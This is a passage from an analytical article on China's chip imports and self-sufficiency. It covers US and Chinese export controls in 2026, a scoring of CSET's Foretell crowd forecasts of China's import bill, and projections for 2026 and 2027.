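Both of those figures include chips from foreign-owned plants in China. Lewis's estimate for Chinese firms alone was 8%. According to Kennedy, Chinese companies had 4.5% of world chip sales in 2024. China accounted for 35% of world chip demand by place of assembly in 2019. Even if Chinese companies now sold all their chips at home, they would meet at most about 13% of China's demand on that measure (4.5 ÷ 35), or 19% of its demand by final users (4.5 ÷ 24). The sales data may omit chips that Huawei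 designs for its own products, and including them would raise both percentages.

The definition matters for leverage. Output from Samsung's factory in Xi'an counts towards the 30%, but Seoul or Washington may be able to influence who can buy those chips. A chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC manufactures counts as Chinese by ownership, but Taiwan or the United States can still cut off the supply.

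Production statistics seem to give a much more flattering answer. China made 484.3 billion chips in 2025, imported 591.7 billion and exported 349.5 billion. The number it used, ignoring changes in stocks, was therefore:

484.3 + 591.7 − 349.5 = 726.5 billion

Net imports were 242.2 billion, a third of the total. By this count China was two-thirds self-sufficient, more than twice the rate Shivakumar and colleagues give.

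The count gives every chip equal weight. A million AI processors at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, or 7% of the 2025 import bill, but they would make up less than 0.0002% of the chips imported, so losing all of them would not visibly change the count. Adding imports to domestic output may also count some chips twice, because a factory that packages an imported die may report it again as output.

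Chinese planners still set targets in units. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, lists annual production of 600 billion chips among the goals it expected in the 2026–2030 five-year plan. That would raise self-sufficiency by count to 83% if use stayed at the 2025 level, and China could meet the goal entirely with cheap chips. The same list includes breakthroughs at the 3 to 5 nanometre level, which would do far more to reduce American leverage. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, aims for roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, according to American Affairs. Ryu Yongwook of the National University of Singapore told DW in 2026 that China was "nowhere near" self-sufficiency.

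### Controls on both sides in late 2026

Washington has relaxed some restrictions on AI chips and tightened others. By March 2026 the Trump administration had approved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, then its second most powerful AI processor, and of a comparable AMD chip. The official in charge of export controls later pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

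The Chinese government was less eager to buy. Shivakumar and colleagues write that officials discouraged the use of American processors "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips. Perry World House wrote in 2026 that the government had not yet approved H200 imports. Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China although it had American approval, according to a Bloomberg report of 18 November in Deccan Chronicle.

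The United States also acted to limit the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A new rule restricts American exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, EconoTimes reports.

Hardly any of this will show up in the integrated circuit row of the customs table, which leaves out AI processors mounted in servers and computing rented abroad. In 2024, China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. That order could have a more visible effect, because equipment makers in China import many such chips as separate parts, and replacing them would lower the bill.

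## Forecasting the figure: the Foretell and INFER questions

### Why CSET asked for forecasts

In November 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, began asking the public to forecast China's chip import bill. It used Foretell, a pilot project that combined volunteers' probabilities for near-term events into crowd forecasts. CSET chose events that bore on bigger policy questions, in this case how much of the foreign chip supply chain China would still be able to use.

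CSET described four scenarios, which depend on China's access to foreign chips and to the foreign equipment for making them.

| | Equipment stays available | Equipment controls tighten |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips stay available** | I. China imports chips while building up its own industry | II. China remains dependent on imported chips |
| **Chip controls tighten** | III. China makes more of its own chips, many of them older types | IV. China loses access to advanced chips |

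Supplier countries keep the most leverage in scenario II, because China can still buy chips but struggles to build the factories that would replace those imports. In scenario IV, the world's chip supply chains split in two, and foreign chip companies suffer lasting losses as well.

CSET used total chip imports as one of three metrics for China's access to chips, along with US chip exports to China and changes in export policy. Most analysts instead use the import bill to measure how much China needs foreign chips. A high bill fits both readings, but a fall means lost access on CSET's reading and less dependence on the other. Scenario I blurs the two readings, because in it China gradually stops needing foreign chips, so imports could fall without anyone cutting off the supply.

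US policy since October 2022 most resembles scenario IV, with controls on both advanced chips and equipment. But the import bill set a record in yuan in 2025, which fits scenario I or II better, because controls aimed at the most advanced chips barely change the total.

### The two import questions

Foretell opened the question about 2021 on 18 November 2020 and closed it on 1 March 2021. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archived page, *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), records 71 forecasts from 59 people. The follow-up about 2022, archived under the same title (2021), ran from 20 April 2021 to 1 January 2023 and received 620 forecasts from 70 people. Both questions used UN Comtrade data for HS 8542.

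| 2021 total, $ billion | Final crowd forecast | 2022 total, $ billion | Final crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 260 | 4% | Under 320 | 1% |
| 260–300 | 16% | 320–350 | 3% |
| 300–340 | 46% | 350–380 | 20% |
| 340–380 | 27% | 380–410 | 40% |
| **Over 380 (occurred)** | **8%** | **Over 410 (occurred)** | **36%** |

The crowd's mean forecast for 2021 was $325 billion. The actual total was about $433 billion.

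A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. For each range, take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for the range that occurred, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The final forecasts score as follows:

2021: 0.04² + 0.16² + 0.46² + 0.27² + (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 1.16

2022: 0.01² + 0.03² + 0.20² + 0.40² + (1 − 0.36)² ≈ 0.61

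Someone who knew nothing and gave each range a 20% chance would have scored 0.80. The crowd did worse for 2021 and somewhat better for 2022.

The Brier score does not depend on the order of the ranges, so the 40% that the crowd put just below the correct range in 2022 counts against the forecast as much as 40% on "under $320 billion" would have. The ranked probability score corrects this by comparing running totals, such as the probability that imports would be $380 billion or less. The 2022 forecast scores about 0.47 on this measure, much better than the 1.20 for equal odds. The 2021 forecast scores about 1.34, still worse than equal odds.

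### Why the 2021 forecast was so low

The pandemic boom explains most of the $108 billion gap between the crowd's mean forecast and the outcome. Demand for laptops and tablets to work from home led to chip shortages in several industries, including carmaking, according to *The Race for Semiconductor Supremacy* (2021) by CSPC, a Washington policy centre. The number of chips China imported rose 23.7% in the first nine months of 2021 (Cao, 2022, South China Morning Post). China's own chip output also grew, and in July 2021 it was 41.3% higher than a year earlier (Ma, 2021, *China's chip output surges in July*).

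But the crowd also started from an outdated figure. CSET noted that the forecasts were made before 2020 data were available, which was presumably true of Comtrade data. However, China Customs had published a 2020 total of about $350 billion in mid-January 2021, six weeks before the question closed. The crowd's final forecast still put the probability of a total of $340 billion or less at about two in three, so it considered a fall likely. The 59 forecasters made 71 forecasts, so at most 12 were revisions.

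A mechanical rule would have done much better. The rule applies each of the seven yearly changes from 2014 to 2020, which ranged from about −6% to +20%, to the $350 billion. Three of the seven results are above $380 billion, three are between $340 billion and $380 billion, and one is lower. Turning those counts into probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.53. The rule requires only the latest customs figure and the past yearly changes, with no knowledge of the chip shortage, though it is easy to pick a good rule in hindsight.

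### What forecasters could have known in December 2022

Forecasters had far more information about 2022, because the question stayed open until the year ended. In early December, China Customs put imports for January to November at $381.2 billion, according to *China's chip imports record steepest drop this year amid manufacturing disruptions* (Cao, 2022). That total was above $380 billion, so only the top two ranges were still possible unless the Comtrade figure turned out lower. Three weeks later, the crowd still put a combined 24% on the lower three, probably because some forecasters never updated. Removing that 24% and scaling the top two ranges up to 100% would have put the top range at 47%.

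December imports had to exceed $28.8 billion for the total to pass $410 billion. November's were $30.1 billion, according to CCCME, the Chinese trade chamber for machinery and electronics, and October's work out at about $34 billion. Three simple projections for December show how close the call was:

| Assumption for December 2022 | December, $ billion | Full year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Same as November | 30.1 | 411 |
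| Falls as fast as from October to November | 26.5 | 408 |
| Same fall on the year as in November (27%) | 32.6 | 414 |

A forecaster who had done this arithmetic might have given the top range a probability of about 60%. The full-year total was about $416 billion, 1.5% above the threshold. Missing by such a narrow margin is only weak evidence that the crowd forecast badly, but the crowd did make a mistake by leaving a quarter of the probability on ranges that were all but ruled out.

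### Companion questions and the end of the programme

CSET also asked Foretell forecasters about US chip exports to China and Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, which it defined as heading 8486 plus four narrower codes.

| Companion question | Closed | Range that occurred | Crowd's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | March 2021 | Over $5.7 billion | 11% | 1.02 |
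| Chinese equipment imports, 2021 | March 2021 | $40–50 billion | 13% | 1.05 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | January 2023 | $8.5–10 billion | 71% | 0.12 |
| Chinese equipment imports, 2022 | January 2023 | $35–45 billion | 53% | 0.31 |

The crowd's forecasts were too low on all three questions that closed in March 2021 and did better than equal odds on all three that closed in January 2023, counting the questions on the import bill. The forecasters had almost a full year of data for the later questions and almost none for the earlier ones, and a single boom caused all three early misses, so these results don't show that they had improved.

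The two import questions alone are not enough to establish how skilled the crowd was. Even when a crowd is well calibrated, events it rates at 8% happen about one time in twelve, and events it rates at 36% happen more than one time in three.

Foretell also asked about US equipment exports to China in the first half of 2021. An administrator voided that question "due to a data error" and issued a new one for 2022, which the platform scored in August 2023.

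According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions, in January 2022. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company behind the platform, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided seed funding. The research organisation RAND took over INFER in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). The programme has since closed. Its read-only archive covers 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions and would be a much better basis for judging the crowd's forecasts.

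Nobody seems to have asked the public to forecast the total import bill since then. Later questions have been narrower. The RAND programme asked about China's progress in lithography, as it explained in *China's lithography leap*. *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, concerns orders for AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. Such questions are closer to what export controls target.

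### How to write such a question

The source has to be settled first, because reputable sites give very different figures. OEC, a trade-data site, puts China's 2022 chip imports at $232 billion, little more than half the customs total. Sites like this often use data that researchers have adjusted to reconcile importers' reports with exporters'. If Foretell had used OEC's figure, the lowest range would have been correct in 2022 instead of the highest.

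Currency conversion can also decide the answer. Li (2022), writing for the chip-industry outlet JW Insights, converted ten months of 2022 imports, 2.31 trillion yuan, to $319.67 billion. China Customs' dollar figures give about $351 billion. Li's conversion implies 7.2 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate when the article appeared, but the yuan had been stronger for most of the year. The $31 billion difference is wider than one of Foretell's answer ranges. The same problem recurred in 2026. Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) converts China's total trade to $6.3 trillion, while Yicai Global gives $6.52 trillion.

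The question also needs a set date for reading the figure, since statistics offices revise their data and Comtrade can be slow. Foretell set no such date and resolved the 2021 question almost a year after 2021 ended. A smaller flaw was that two of the answer ranges in its 2022 question included exactly $380 billion.

A version for 2027 could read: "What will be the US dollar value of China's imports from the world under HS 8542 in 2027, according to UN Comtrade on 1 September 2028?" If Comtrade had no figure by then, the question would be resolved using the dollar edition of China Customs' December 2027 table.

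### Forecasting 2026 and 2027

Year-to-date data are the best starting point for a forecast, but rising prices can make the resulting estimate too low within months. China imported $182 billion of chips in the first four months of 2026, according to *China's Imports Hit Record Levels in Early 2026* (2026) by the consultancy Andaman Partners. Tripling that gives $546 billion for the year, a total that imports had probably passed by the end of October. Professional forecasters also underestimated growth in China's total goods imports. In April, 17 economists polled by Bloomberg expected 5% growth in 2026, according to investingLive's *China imports set to overtake exports for first time since 2021* (2026), but growth over the first ten months was 29% in dollars.

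The earlier extrapolation gave a 2026 total of about $680 billion to $710 billion, depending on growth in November and December. Growth of 50% in those months would put the total near $695 billion.

The 50% growth figure is a judgement, but some slowdown from October's pace of about 70% looks likely. Feng Lin, an analyst at the rating firm Golden Credit, told 张 that growth in China's total exports would probably slow from 35% in October to about 26% in November, and chip imports have tended to follow exports. A range of $675 billion to $715 billion allows for growth of 24% to 74% in the last two months. An 80% chance that the total falls within that range seems reasonable.

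The 2027 total is much harder to forecast, because there are no year-to-date data and the total depends almost entirely on prices. The average price of an imported chip rose 78.3% in the year to October 2026, according to broker research summarised in 中财网's *AI出口狂潮推高外贸数据 全球芯片涨价成核心引擎* (2026). The dollar value of chip imports rose by about as much, so the number of chips hardly changed. October's imports were worth roughly $62 billion. Even if prices and volumes stayed at their October levels, the 2027 bill would be about $750 billion, 8% more than in 2026.

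Brokers expect new factories to slow the rise in chip prices in 2027, according to 中财网's *AI出口贡献近四成增长 芯片涨价驱动但明年趋缓* (2026). That is compatible with a central estimate of $750 billion, but the range around it has to be wide. Memory makes up about half of the bill, so the total would be about $560 billion if memory prices halved from their October level and about $940 billion if they rose by half. An 80% range of $550 billion to $950 billion covers both cases. This is wider than the changes between 2013 and 2025 would suggest, when the bill never moved by more than about 24% in a year, but in 2026 it rose by more than 60%.

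Sensible answer ranges for 2027 would therefore be up to $600 billion, $600 to $700 billion, $700 to $800 billion, $800 to $900 billion, and over $900 billion, each with a starting probability of 15 to 25%. Forecasters will first be able to revise those odds with 2027 data in March 2027, when China Customs publishes its combined figures for January and February.
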